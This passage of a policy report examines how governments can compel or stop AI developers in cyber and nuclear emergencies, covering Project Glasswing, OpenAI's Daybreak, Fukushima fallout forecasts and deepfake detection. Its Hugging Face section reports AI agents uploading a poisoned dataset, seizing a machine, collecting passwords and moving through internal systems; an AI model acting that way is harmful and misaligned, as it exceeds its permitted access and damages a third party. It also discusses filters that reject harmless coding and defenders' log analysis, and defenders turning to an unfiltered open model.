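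The models were unavailable for about 18 days, and foreign defenders were affected most. On 26 June, the Commerce Department let approved organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes them as US organisations and says the company was still discussing its international partners with the government on 30 June. A Polish engineer at an approved American company could therefore have got the model back before a Polish company did. There is no public estimate of how many attacks succeeded because defenders lost these tools. The number may be small because other models remained available, but the same order during an attack like WannaCry could have done serious harm.

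The government withdrew the order on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with officials on rules for future models. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic also added a filter that blocked Amazon's method more than 99% of the time but also rejected more coding requests that were harmless. It promised the government dedicated staff and "a significant compute allocation" for testing and research. The order to stop thus helped the government obtain some of the resources it would want if it diverted AI development.

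The order's legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the US can count as exporting it to that person's country. But someone who sends a question to a model receives only an answer, not the model's weights, and the Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these controls. The department could reply that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by training their own model on its answers. One company sued on 23 June, a week before the government withdrew the order. Sending the weights to a foreign cyber agency would much more clearly be an export, so a country that wanted to run the model on its own computers would probably need American permission.

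The government can also get developers to act without an order. OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners that month because the government had asked it to. Some European lawmakers described the US ability to cut off access as a "kill switch", and a company that wants to stay on good terms with Washington might cut off access if asked.

### The EU, the UK and China

| | Making a developer supply | Making it stop | Letting competitors cooperate |
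|---|---|---|---|
| US | Priority orders, and a rarely used power to allocate | Export controls, with doubtful authority over remote use | Voluntary agreements |
| EU | Priority requests that companies can decline | Power to restrict or recall a general-purpose model | Self-assessed exemptions and official guidance |
| UK | Emergency regulations, including requisition | Emergency regulations | Ministerial orders |
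| China | Requisition, and orders to produce supplies | Suspension of services and temporary export controls | An exemption for disaster relief |

The EU can stop a developer more easily than it can make one help. The Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act, which has applied since May 2026, lets the European Commission ask companies to prioritize certain goods during a serious shortage, once EU governments have declared an emergency. A company can decline if it explains why, but must follow through if it accepts. The law was written with physical goods such as masks in mind, so it may not cover running an AI model. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can order the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict it or take it off the European market, and can fine a developer that disobeys up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

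Britain has wider powers but has never used them. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can make emergency regulations to requisition property, with or without compensation, or to ban an activity. They must first be satisfied that the need is urgent and that existing law may be inadequate. Parliament must approve the regulations within seven days, and they lapse after 30 days unless ministers make new ones. The emergency can start abroad but must threaten serious damage in the UK, so ministers couldn't use the Act to seize chips purely for hospitals in Kenya.

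China's government has the clearest authority to compel supply. The Emergency Response Law, revised in 2024, lets authorities requisition equipment and facilities and require companies to produce emergency supplies. The authorities must return what they take and pay compensation. The Cybersecurity Law applies these powers to emergencies caused by cyber incidents. China can also impose temporary export controls on goods, technologies and services for up to two years. Because these controls cover services, Beijing would find it easier than Washington to justify an order blocking foreigners' remote access to domestic models. But many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, and an export order cannot recall copies already abroad.

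The most prominent recent American agreement adds no power of this kind. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. It also concerns how the companies supervise themselves, so it does not cover whether a developer should give its chips to a hospital.

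### When two governments claim the same computers

Suppose the Californian developer in the invented case runs many of its models in a data centre near Montreal, and Canada wants the chips for its hospitals. Canada's Emergencies Act lets the cabinet, in some kinds of declared emergency, take control of property and direct people to provide essential services. The attack then spreads to American hospitals, and the US government sends the developer a priority order for the same computing capacity.

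The developer can't obey both the US and Canadian governments, and each can make the chips useless to the other. Canada controls the building and its power supply. The US can punish the company's executives and forbid them to let Canadians use the model. Whichever government acts first may get what it wants for a few days, but both countries could easily end up with less help than if they had shared.

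An ordinary contract would not settle this, because it usually excuses a supplier when a government order prevents delivery. Canada could ask for a stronger contract that reserved particular chips on Canadian soil and put a copy of the weights there in advance. It would also let Canadian staff run the model for a fixed period if the developer had to withdraw. The US would have to license the export of the weights beforehand. Developers might also refuse, since they would have to protect each extra copy from theft.

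Only the two governments could promise not to use their emergency powers against each other. A 1974 oil treaty provides a precedent. It requires members of the International Energy Agency to keep emergency stocks, and a 7% loss of supply can trigger consumption cuts and oil sharing by an agreed formula. US law protects participating oil companies from antitrust and breach-of-contract claims. Members have preferred to release their stocks together, so the formula is largely untested.

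A similar formula for compute could guarantee each country enough for its hospitals and water utilities before dividing the rest. It would be hard to negotiate because the US has most of the chips and the least to gain from sharing them. A narrower bargain is more plausible. Countries that host American-run data centres could promise not to seize them, and the US could promise not to cut off the capacity those countries had reserved for essential services. Canada could offer that bargain today, but Kenya has little AI computing capacity to bargain with, so it would need a larger group of countries to reserve a share for it.

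## What AI developers can do in a large cyber emergency

If Kenya secured a share of an AI developer's chips, it would still have to use the model's answers to get pumps and hospital systems working. That takes six steps: find a flaw in the software, confirm that it is real, write a fix, test the fix, install it, and restore what the attackers damaged. AI has made finding flaws much faster, but installing fixes and restoring systems still depend mostly on people, old equipment and permission to interrupt a service.

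No developer is known to have taken all six steps in a large international emergency. The best evidence comes from two defensive programmes in 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak, and from the attack on Hugging Face that July.

### From finding a flaw to restoring a system

A model finds flaws by reading a program's code for mistakes, such as a missing check on the length of an input. Many copies can search different programs at once, so more compute leads fairly directly to finding more possible flaws. By 22 May, Claude Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects (software whose code anyone can read), according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

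Someone has to confirm each suspected flaw that a model reports. Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, received five reports from Mythos. Three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a security flaw (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). A model can help by demonstrating the attack. Mythos Preview did this for wolfSSL, an encryption library in billions of devices, by building a way to forge the certificates that identify a bank's website. But Anthropic still pays six outside security firms to check what its models find, and it says this human review limits how fast it can report flaws.

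AI can also draft a fix, but someone who knows the program has to decide whether to accept it. Open-source maintainers are often volunteers. Anthropic says they took two weeks on average to fix a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview, and some asked the company to send reports more slowly. Businesses that own their code can move faster. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security product used a weaker model to fix more than 2,100 flaws, mostly in their own software.

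Testing shows whether the fix stops the attack without breaking anything else. A model can write tests and run them on a copy of the software, which may be enough for a website. A water utility would probably also want to try the fix on a spare controller, because a wrong command could damage a pump.

Some security fixes take much longer to install than others. A web browser can update itself overnight, while a utility may have to wait for scheduled maintenance. In Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries* (2026), Jim Sherlock of the security firm ProCircular expects suppliers to release fixes faster than maintenance schedules allow. One release from Palo Alto Networks, another security company, already contained over five times the usual number of fixes. Repairs to the layered, decades-old software of some power and water companies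 could take weeks or months, according to The Strategist's *After Mythos, Australia should prepare to battle for access to frontier AI*.

To restore a damaged system, responders have to remove the intruders, replace stolen passwords and rebuild machines. AI can trace what the attackers did, but its account might include events that never happened. The training organisation SANS therefore recommends rebuilding from copies known to be clean instead of relying on a model's reconstruction of the attack. AI also can't replace a missing backup. If the hospitals in the invented case had no backups, and the attackers had used strong encryption properly, even the best model would be unlikely to recover the patient records.

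### Why more computing power may achieve nothing

Suppose the attackers have damaged 600 pumping stations in Canada, Kenya and Poland. Each station runs slightly different software, so each needs its own search, fix and test. The weekly capacities below are invented.

| Step | Main limit | Stations a week |
|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw | Compute | 5,000 |
| Confirm it | Security analysts | 400 |
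| Write a fix | Engineers who know the software | 300 |
| Test the fix | Spare equipment | 120 |
| Install it | Crews, and times when the pumps can stop | 40 |
| Restore the station | Operators and replacement parts | 60 |

Every station has to go through every step, so the number finished each week can't exceed the smallest capacity in the table, which is 40. The whole job takes 600 ÷ 40 = 15 weeks, plus a short delay while the first stations go through the steps.

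The search takes only about 20 hours, so doubling the compute for it would save a developer 10 hours on a job that would still take about 15 weeks. Doubling the installation crews would cut the job to 10 weeks. The crews could then handle 80 stations a week, and restoration would become the slowest step at 60 a week. If restoration also rose to 80 a week, the job would take seven and a half weeks.

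If all 600 stations used the same controller, one fix would work for all of them, and most of the work before installation would shrink. The crews would still have to visit every station, so installation would account for an even larger share of the delay.

Extra compute would help a lot if nobody had found the flaw the attackers were using, because finding it would then be the slowest step. The same chips could also run models that work out which stations an attacker can reach from the internet, so that crews can go to those first. A government should therefore find out which step is slowest before it asks a developer to stop a training run.

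Finding more flaws than anyone can fix also creates problems. Attackers have reason to steal a list of unrepaired flaws, and some of the searching is wasted. Garrity found 18 cases in which maintainers had fixed a flaw before Anthropic reported it to them.

### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 to let selected organisations use its Mythos Preview model to find and fix software flaws before attackers had similar models. By late May, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, mostly in their own software, according to Anthropic. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 flaws its partners had fixed in total.

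In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Each had to meet security requirements before getting access. Anthropic also said it would shift its support from finding flaws towards fixing them and getting the fixes installed.

The most detailed figures are for open-source software. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had counted 37,966 possible flaws. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and judged 94% to be real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 to maintainers, including 3,225 without the same independent check, and knew that maintainers had released 629 fixes, about one for every eight reports. It cautions that users may not have installed them.

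The gap between possible flaws and fixes has grown. When Garrity looked in September, Anthropic's totals were 26,153 possible flaws and 421 fixes. If the two counts cover the same kinds of findings, Anthropic's models found about 57 more possible flaws for every additional fix. The gap seems to reflect a shortage of people much more than a shortage of chips, though some delay is normal because the industry usually allows 90 days between reporting a flaw and publishing it. Maintainers also sometimes fix flaws without announcing it.

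Outsiders can check only part of this. Garrity, who works for the vulnerability data company VulnCheck, compared Anthropic's claim of 421 fixes with its public ledger of findings, which listed 202. Poor record-keeping could explain the difference, because Anthropic had updated the ledger only twice, in bulk. Garrity also found that Claude rated flaws as more severe than the maintainers did, which is more worrying for anyone deciding what to repair first. Of the flaws that both had rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers. Garrity still considers AI tools very useful for finding flaws.

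The security expert Bruce Schneier is more sceptical. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he rejects the claim that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do and criticises Anthropic for withholding details. Anthropic replies that details would help attackers until users had installed the fixes. That is reasonable, but it means outsiders mostly can't check Anthropic's largest claim, that its partners found 10,000 flaws. There is better outside evidence of Mythos's ability to carry out attacks. Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks.

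### What OpenAI's trusted access programmes supplied

OpenAI's main trusted access programme, Daybreak, has two levels. Daybreak Blue offers the company's general models for common defensive work. Daybreak Red gives approved organisations specialised models for more sensitive jobs, such as simulated break-ins. One of the specialised models, GPT-5.6-Cyber, is less likely to refuse risky tasks, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*.

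In August, OpenAI expanded a scheme that lets security and consulting firms, including Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike and Cisco, use its cyber models on a customer's behalf without giving the customer access (OpenAI, *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*, 2026). This could save time in an emergency, because a hospital could get help from a firm that knew its systems without going through OpenAI's vetting. However, response firms were already turning most organisations away that autumn, so a hospital without a contract might still have to wait.

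The $1 billion that OpenAI committed in September covers subsidised access, training, technical support and partnerships. Much of this is OpenAI's own service, so the total depends partly on the price OpenAI sets. OpenAI wants defenders to use the subsidised access within six months, according to *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). When it made the commitment, 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using Daybreak.

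After attacks on American water systems, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities technical help, access to Daybreak and up to $1 million in free use of its models. OpenAI says their staff checked code, developed fixes and confirmed that the fixes worked without interrupting the water supply. This is close to the help that Canada, Kenya and Poland would want, though on a small scale. OpenAI did not name the utilities, so outsiders cannot confirm how much difference it made.

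When OpenAI announced $1 billion for its cyber program Daybreak, it didn't say how many flaws had been found or fixed. It said that the utilities at its second meeting for the sector served more than half the US population, but Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak* points out that this figure describes attendance at a meeting. More than 30 open-source projects had agreed to join Patch the Planet, which OpenAI founded with the security firm Trail of Bits, according to ITPro's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cyber program*.

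Free access to AI models is not enough if a utility has no staff who can use them. IAPS's *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* favours giving defenders strong models before others get them, but warns that many infrastructure operators lack the money, expertise or incentives to use AI, or don't trust it. OpenAI has begun a training pilot for American water systems and local governments, which partly addresses this problem. Kenya's utilities would need similar training.

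### How Hugging Face defended itself

In July 2026, Hugging Face had to defend itself with AI at short notice. OpenAI's agents had uploaded a dataset with hidden commands that ran when Hugging Face's computers processed it. The agents took control of a machine, collected passwords and moved into several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face did not yet know whose agents they were when it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July.

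An AI monitoring system detected the attack by connecting signals that might have looked harmless separately. The staff then had to work out what the agents had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first sent parts of the log to leading commercial models, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because the log contained real attack code. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies these models as Claude Opus and Fable, though Hugging Face did not name them.

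The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own computers. They finished in hours work that would usually take days, without having to send any of the stolen passwords in the log outside the company. Hugging Face closed the flaw, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced passwords. It found that the attackers had reached some internal datasets, but saw no sign of tampering with its public models.

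"Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission," Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's co-founder and chief executive, told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*. He has a commercial interest in this conclusion, since his company distributes open models. In its own, more cautious report, Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own computers, and said the episode was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models.

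The episode also does not prove that GLM-5.2 was better than its American rivals. Its main advantage was that it was available, and nobody compared it with an American model with its filters switched off. Forlini reports that GLM-5.2 helped detect the attack, but Hugging Face credits it only with the analysis afterwards.

### Whether defenders should get looser safeguards

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, responded that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handled without trouble. He is probably right about log analysis. Attackers can also download the Chinese model GLM-5.2, so a filter on a commercial model mostly hinders defenders.

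His argument is weaker for tasks that only the strongest models can do. If no downloadable model can find a particular kind of flaw, a filter on the commercial model may keep that ability from criminals. Anthropic said in May that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of models like Mythos Preview. The Hugging Face attack, which came from a developer's own models, also shows what such models can do without enough restraint. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* describes the incident as a failure of safeguards that were too weak on the attacking models and too strict on the ones the defenders tried.

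Attackers and defenders ask similar questions, which makes it hard to design filters that block only the attackers. Someone who asks how a malicious program works may want to stop it or improve it. Developers can avoid this problem with trusted access programmes, in which they vet the user instead of each request. But a criminal could steal an approved user's password, an employee could misuse the model, and vetting can take longer than the attack. Anthropic had been offering security professionals an exemption from some of its filters since May, though Hugging Face did not mention applying for one.

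A developer could loosen its filters for certain users and tasks. For example, it could let a known hospital analyse malicious code found on the hospital's computers, while still blocking requests to write new attacks. For riskier work, OpenAI may require its partners to agree on which systems they can test, keep logs and have a person supervise. Such conditions seem sensible in an emergency, as long as the developer settles most of them beforehand and any extra access ends automatically.

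Downloadable models avoid the delay, and no company or government can switch them off during an attack. But their developers cannot monitor misuse or withdraw them if they turn out to be dangerous. A defender loses nothing by using an existing open model for a task it already does well. Publishing the weights of a model as capable as Mythos would be much riskier.

### The warnings of June and August

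On 22 June, the heads of the cyber agencies in the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, jointly warned that they expected AI to transform both attack and defence. They wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months" in NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). They urged organisations to disconnect systems that don't need outside access, install fixes faster, deal with software that no longer gets updates, and practise recovering from an attack.

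CyberScoop's *Five Eyes alliance say advanced AI hacking models months away* notes that the agencies did not cite any secret evidence for their timeline, so the public has to take it partly on trust. The attack on Hugging Face about three weeks later showed that AI agents could carry out a serious intrusion, but the agents were OpenAI's own, so the attack is weak evidence of what ordinary criminals could do by then. The agencies' advice would be useful even if they were wrong about the timing. Most of it concerns installation and recovery, the slow steps in the pumping-station example.

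In August, more than 100 companies signed an open letter on cyber defence. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Cisco, IBM, SAP and Deutsche Telekom (Crellin, 2026, *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats*). In the full text, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, the companies ask every organisation to treat cyber defence as an urgent incident that takes priority over everything except critical business operations. If an operator can't install a fix without interrupting an essential service, it should use another protection and check that the protection works. For example, a water utility might disconnect a controller from the internet.

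The letter asks governments to fund cyber defence, expand trusted access programmes more quickly and punish attackers. It asks AI developers for access to models, "significant funding", training and practical support. But a government could not rely on the letter in an emergency, because it does not commit any developer to a sum of money, a number of engineers or an amount of compute, sets no deadline, and includes no promise to interrupt a training run or help foreign hospitals. Many signatories also sell the products that the letter encourages others to use, though that doesn't make the advice wrong. OpenAI's $1 billion, announced a week later, was a separate promise.

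### Why middle powers may be left out

Canada, Kenya and Poland would start from different positions. The Financial Times named 14 countries with organisations in the June expansion of Project Glasswing, according to IDM's *Anthropic Expands AI Cyber Defence Program to ANZ*. Canada and several EU countries were on the list, but Kenya and Poland were not. Anthropic would not confirm the list and said there were more than 15 countries, so the list is probably incomplete. CERT Polska's work with OpenAI would at least give Poland a contact that Kenya may lack.

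A government may stop a willing developer from helping. According to ORF Middle East, the White House blocked a proposal by Anthropic in the spring to widen access to Mythos from about 50 organisations to 120, citing national security and a shortage of compute. The larger expansion in June went ahead after Anthropic worked with the US government.

The US government also expects to see new models first. According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a June 2026 executive order lets developers choose to give it an exclusive preview before any other trusted partner gets access. Foreign agencies would then have less time to learn how a model works. They can also lose access suddenly. In early June, the EU reached an agreement with Anthropic for ENISA to use Mythos 5, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. Within days, the June US directive had made the model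 unavailable.

One remedy is for allies to negotiate better access. The United States Studies Centre's *Australia shouldn't try to build its own frontier AI* recommends this for Australia, along with investing in data centres and critical minerals instead of competing with American developers. An ally with something to offer may well get better access than one that only asks for help. But the June directive applied to allies too, so Australia would need a promise that access would continue during a crisis.

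Chatham House prefers coordination among middle powers through an existing network for sharing information about AI risks, whose members include the EU, Britain, Japan and Kenya. It wants the network to share warnings about threats and support response teams that can work across borders. These countries could also bargain with AI companies as a group, since the companies want customer trust and stable markets. The network is Kenya's most promising diplomatic option because Kenya is already a member, though the network was not designed for political action.

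The German Marshall Fund suggests a transatlantic working group to settle disputes over export controls, and a wider coalition that could agree on access to advanced models. Countries such as Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea have some leverage in such talks, because the AI industry depends on their chip-making technology. Poland might benefit through the EU. Kenya has no comparable leverage, and a coalition based on control of the supply chain could easily leave it out.

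Countries can also avoid depending on a single supplier. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht recommends combining somewhat weaker domestic models with several deals to import the strongest ones. Hugging Face's experience supports this approach for routine analysis, where a good model can be more useful than a better one that is unavailable. A country could download a model instead of training its own, but it would still need enough chips to run it and people who had practised with it.

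For Kenya, the cheapest improvements may have little to do with access to AI. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that the effort to keep powerful models from attackers could draw money and attention away from improving basic cyber infrastructure. A government that spent years bargaining for the best model could neglect that infrastructure too. If Kenya's hospitals kept offline backups and its utilities could run their pumps by hand, patient records and water would still be available while the government waited for an answer from an AI developer in California.

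## What AI developers can do in a nuclear emergency

An AI developer would be less useful in a nuclear emergency than in a cyberattack. Its models can find and fix software flaws, but a nuclear emergency may require cooling water for a damaged reactor or doctors for burned patients. How much outside computing could help depends heavily on the kind of emergency.

| Emergency | Who leads | What outside computing could add | Evidence |
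|---|---|---|---|
| Accident at a power plant | The plant's operator and the national government, with the IAEA coordinating foreign help | Fallout forecasts, analysis of measurements | A treaty, exercises and past accidents |
| Crisis between nuclear-armed states | Heads of government and military commanders | Checks on false reports, defence of civilian networks | Proposals, and two US-China understandings |
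| Aftermath of a detonation | The national government, usually with its armed forces | Damage maps, logistics, translation, public information | Proposals, and experience from other disasters |

### How a country asks for help after an accident

In September 1986, governments adopted the Assistance Convention alongside the notification treaty that followed Chernobyl. A member country that needs help can ask any other member, directly or through the IAEA, even if the accident happened in another country. For example, Poland could ask for help if a reactor in a neighbouring country sent fallout over the border. Members must tell the IAEA which experts, equipment and materials they could lend, and on what financial terms.

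The IAEA's Incident and Emergency Centre in Vienna takes requests at any hour. It has 29 permanent experts and more than 200 staff on standby, according to Counter-IED Report's *From Preparedness to Resilience*. The centre matches requests with offers through the Response and Assistance Network (RANET), a register of what each participating country could provide. The IAEA (2018) describes the procedure in the network's manual:

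1. The country's designated authority fills in an online form, or sends a fax or telephones if it can't. It gives the time and place of the emergency, who is in charge, and which of eight kinds of help it needs, such as radiation surveys, medical support or advice on a damaged reactor.
2. An IAEA assistance officer looks for countries that have registered the right capability. If there are none, the officer can try countries that have shown the capability in exercises. If nobody knows what help is needed, the IAEA can first send a small team to find out.
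3. The IAEA alerts those countries, which decide whether to make an offer. Registering a capability does not oblige a country to send it.
4. The requesting country chooses which offers to accept. Everyone involved signs an action plan that covers tasks, costs, security and confidentiality.
5. The helpers travel to the scene or work from their own offices. The requesting country directs all the help on its territory, and any party can end its part in the arrangement.

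An AI developer would fit most easily into this system by providing remote support, but it could not register itself. Its national authority would first have to certify that its resources are suitable, then register them. ThePrint reports that Nawah Energy, which runs the United Arab Emirates' nuclear plant, has registered in this way. A developer in California would need an American authority to register its resources, preferably before an emergency. Otherwise it might never hear of a request, because the IAEA shares each one only with countries that have registered the relevant capability or that the requesting country has named.

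The tasks in the manual include modelling and forecasting, although none of the eight kinds of help is computing as such. The IAEA can also use the network for capabilities that the manual does not describe. A country can receive information or advice without a signed action plan, so a developer's specialists could answer questions through their government while officials negotiated the rest of the assistance.

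The Convention also prevents the country that asked for help from suing the helpers for damage they cause on its territory, unless the countries agree otherwise. This protection extends to companies acting for the assisting country. Some countries have opted out of this rule. Even so, an engineer advising on a damaged reactor might have better legal protection than one repairing a water utility's pumps.

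### What countries have used so far

Most of the help has been small-scale. The IAEA and its members have searched for lost or stolen radioactive material, worked out how much radiation people received, and advised doctors on treating them. After the Beirut explosion in August 2020, Lebanon asked the IAEA to check whether radiation levels had risen. The IAEA's *Incident and Emergency Preparedness and Response* describes how a team went there to take measurements and analyse samples.

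Exercises have tested larger requests. In one reported by PreventionWeb, 22 countries and three international organisations offered help, including helicopters, monitoring equipment and medical support. The network had 34 member countries at the time. Fifteen IAEA staff worked on the exercise over three days and nights.

The centre was active during the military attacks on Iran in 2026. On 2 March, the IAEA's director general told its board that the centre had found no radiation above normal levels but that the conflict was limiting communications (IAEA, 2026). By June, the agency had experts on standby to travel to the region, he said in another statement to the board (IAEA, 2026).

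However, the network was not part of the response to the Fukushima Daiichi accident in March 2011, the worst nuclear accident since Chernobyl. Nobody requested assistance under the Convention, though Japan got help through other channels, including American aircraft that measured radiation. The network may work well in a large accident, but its past use is weak evidence that it would.

### Why Japan's fallout forecasts did little to guide evacuation

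Japan had prepared for a release of radioactive material with a computer system, SPEEDI (System for Prediction of Environmental Emergency Dose Information). According to The Japan Times' *SPEEDI report deepens suspicions* (2012), it divides the country into squares 250 metres wide and uses weather forecasts to predict where the material will go.

A tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant on the afternoon of 11 March, and SPEEDI began hourly forecasts at 4 pm. Agencies could also ask for forecasts of particular events. Chino's *Verification! Predicted Information Provided from SPEEDI during the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Accident* later compared the forecasts with measurements from monitoring posts.

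| Event | Forecast delivered | What it predicted | What instruments recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned release of gas from reactor 1, 12 March, from about 2 pm | 1.42 pm | Radiation towards Kamihatori, 5.6 km northwest | A sharp rise there at 3 pm |
| Hydrogen explosion at reactor 1, 12 March, 3.36 pm | By 4.49 pm | Radiation towards Namie and Minamisoma | Rises in those directions from 5 pm |
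| Suspected damage to reactor 2, 15 March, about 6 am | 6.51 am | Contamination to the northwest | Contamination there by the evening |

SPEEDI's forecasts of direction were good, but they could not show officials how dangerous the radiation would be. A separate system connected to the plant was supposed to supply the amount of radioactive material released. That information never came, so SPEEDI's operators assumed a release of one unit an hour. The forecasts then showed which places would get more radiation than others, but not whether any would get a harmful dose.

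The government meanwhile ordered evacuations by distance from the plant, first within 3 km, then 10 km, then 20 km. Thousands of people from the town of Namie went to Tsushima, a district to the northwest, and some stayed until 15 March. They had moved farther from the reactors but into the path of some of the worst contamination. The public did not see a SPEEDI map until 23 March.

The missing measurements do not fully explain this. The science ministry used a forecast from the early hours of 15 March to send a monitoring team to the northwest, so at least some officials trusted it enough to decide where to measure. The Japan Times reported that the ministry's own investigation could not establish whether officials had discussed releasing the forecasts to help people evacuate. Apparently, nobody had the necessary job of turning a forecast into a warning.

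Inquiries disagreed about how much SPEEDI could have helped. The Japanese government's inquiry concluded that the system did not work as designed, but that officials should still have used its forecasts. An independent commission agreed that they should have. Parliament's inquiry thought the forecasts had limited value for evacuation and wanted better monitoring instead.

Parliament's inquiry had good reasons for caution. The hourly forecasts were often off by one to three hours, and SPEEDI did badly when there was almost no wind. A mistaken evacuation can also kill people. Dozens of patients from hospitals and care homes near Fukushima died during or soon after the evacuation, mostly because they went without proper care.

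Chino thinks the forecasts were accurate enough for deciding when people to the northwest should shelter on 15 March and leave on 16 March. He worked for the Japan Atomic Energy Agency, whose predecessor developed SPEEDI, so he had a reason to defend it, but the measurements mostly support him on this point. Telling people in the northwest to stay indoors on the morning of 15 March would have done little harm even if the forecast had been wrong. Choosing an evacuation route on 12 March would have been much harder, because an error of two hours could have put a line of cars under the plume.

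### What Fukushima implies for AI forecasts

SPEEDI delivered its 15 March forecast in less than an hour, and the contamination in the northwest built up over the rest of the day. The forecast was already fast enough, so an AI developer that offered only more speed would not have helped much.

More computing could help estimate how much radioactive material was released. If everything else stays the same, releasing twice as much produces twice the dose everywhere. If a forecast for one unit of release gives village A four times the dose rate of village B, and a monitor in A reads 200 microsieverts an hour, the estimate for B is 50. A real release changes from hour to hour, so forecasters must run a separate forecast for each hour's release and collect enough readings to work out all the amounts. Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission began doing this on 17 March and used the results to choose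 areas in which to examine children's thyroids.

The estimate for village B will be wrong if the wind turns earlier than expected. A developer could use its chips to run the forecast thousands of times with slightly different winds and count how often B gets a dangerous dose. This would be more useful than a single precise-looking map. If B gets a dangerous dose in 30% of the runs, officials might tell people there to stay indoors but wait before moving a hospital.

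None of this works without radiation measurements, and systematic monitoring around Fukushima did not start until 15 March, four days after the earthquake. If a general AI model is asked for a forecast without measurements, it might fill the gap with a plausible number. That would be worse than the obviously artificial release rate of one unit an hour that SPEEDI used. Any AI forecast should therefore show which inputs are measurements and which are guesses.

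AI weather models also have a problem of scale. GraphCast, which Google released in 2023, divides the world into cells about 25 km wide. One cell would contain about 10,000 of SPEEDI's squares and cover the whole area of SPEEDI's first hourly forecasts. Finer regional models exist, but a developer would have to test one on the hills and coast around a particular plant before anyone relied on it there.

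International guidance on using AI in nuclear emergencies was still in preparation in 2025. IAEA's *Nuclear and Radiation Safety* (2025) reports that the agency was developing training tools and technical documents on the benefits and problems of AI in emergency response, as well as a publication about AI inside nuclear installations. For now, AI developers' help with fallout forecasts is best regarded as a proposal. Japan's nuclear regulator decided in 2014 to base evacuations on measurements instead of SPEEDI's forecasts, so a developer would have to convince officials who had already been disappointed by one sophisticated system.

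### Exposing false reports in a nuclear crisis

In a crisis between nuclear-armed states, neither the IAEA nor an AI developer has any say over whether anyone uses a weapon. Developers might still reduce the risk of a mistake by exposing false reports or protecting civilian networks, though both ideas are only proposals.

False reports have already reached people in power. In December 2016, Pakistan's defence minister read a fabricated news story about an Israeli nuclear threat and responded by reminding Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. The incident did not escalate, but a convincing fake video of a missile launch during a real crisis could be far more dangerous.

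A developer could search its records to see whether its model had produced the video. A match would be strong evidence that the video is fake, but the lack of one wouldn't show that it is real, because a forger may have used another company's model, or one that anyone can download and run without leaving a record.

Software that tries to recognise forgeries is less reliable. Suppose people post 10,000 videos during a crisis and 100 are fake. A detector that catches 95% of the fakes and wrongly flags 5% of the genuine videos would flag 95 fakes and 495 genuine ones. About five in six warnings would be wrong, so analysts would need other evidence before calling a video false.

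Radiation measurements can sometimes provide evidence against a false report. If someone claimed that a nuclear weapon had exploded near a city, normal readings from several monitoring stations would be a good reason to doubt it. Older IAEA slides list identifying and correcting false information among the agency's tasks in a radiation emergency, and in June 2025 the agency held a meeting that covered AI-generated disinformation.

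Exposing a forgery would rarely help a leader who had only minutes to respond to a warning of attack. It could help more over hours or days, when a fake video might increase public pressure to retaliate. The rival government would also have to believe the correction, and Beijing would have little reason to trust an American company that worked for the Pentagon. The temporary US-Russian centre for the year 2000 problem offers a better model, because officers from both countries watched the same data together. A developer could give both governments the same evidence and explain how to check it.

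### Why work near command systems is dangerous

Protecting hospitals, power and telephones during a crisis could prevent panic and keep a government from mistaking a criminal cyberattack for the start of a war. The danger is that armed forces use some of the same networks. Military bases draw power from civilian grids, and warnings or orders may travel through commercial telecommunications equipment.

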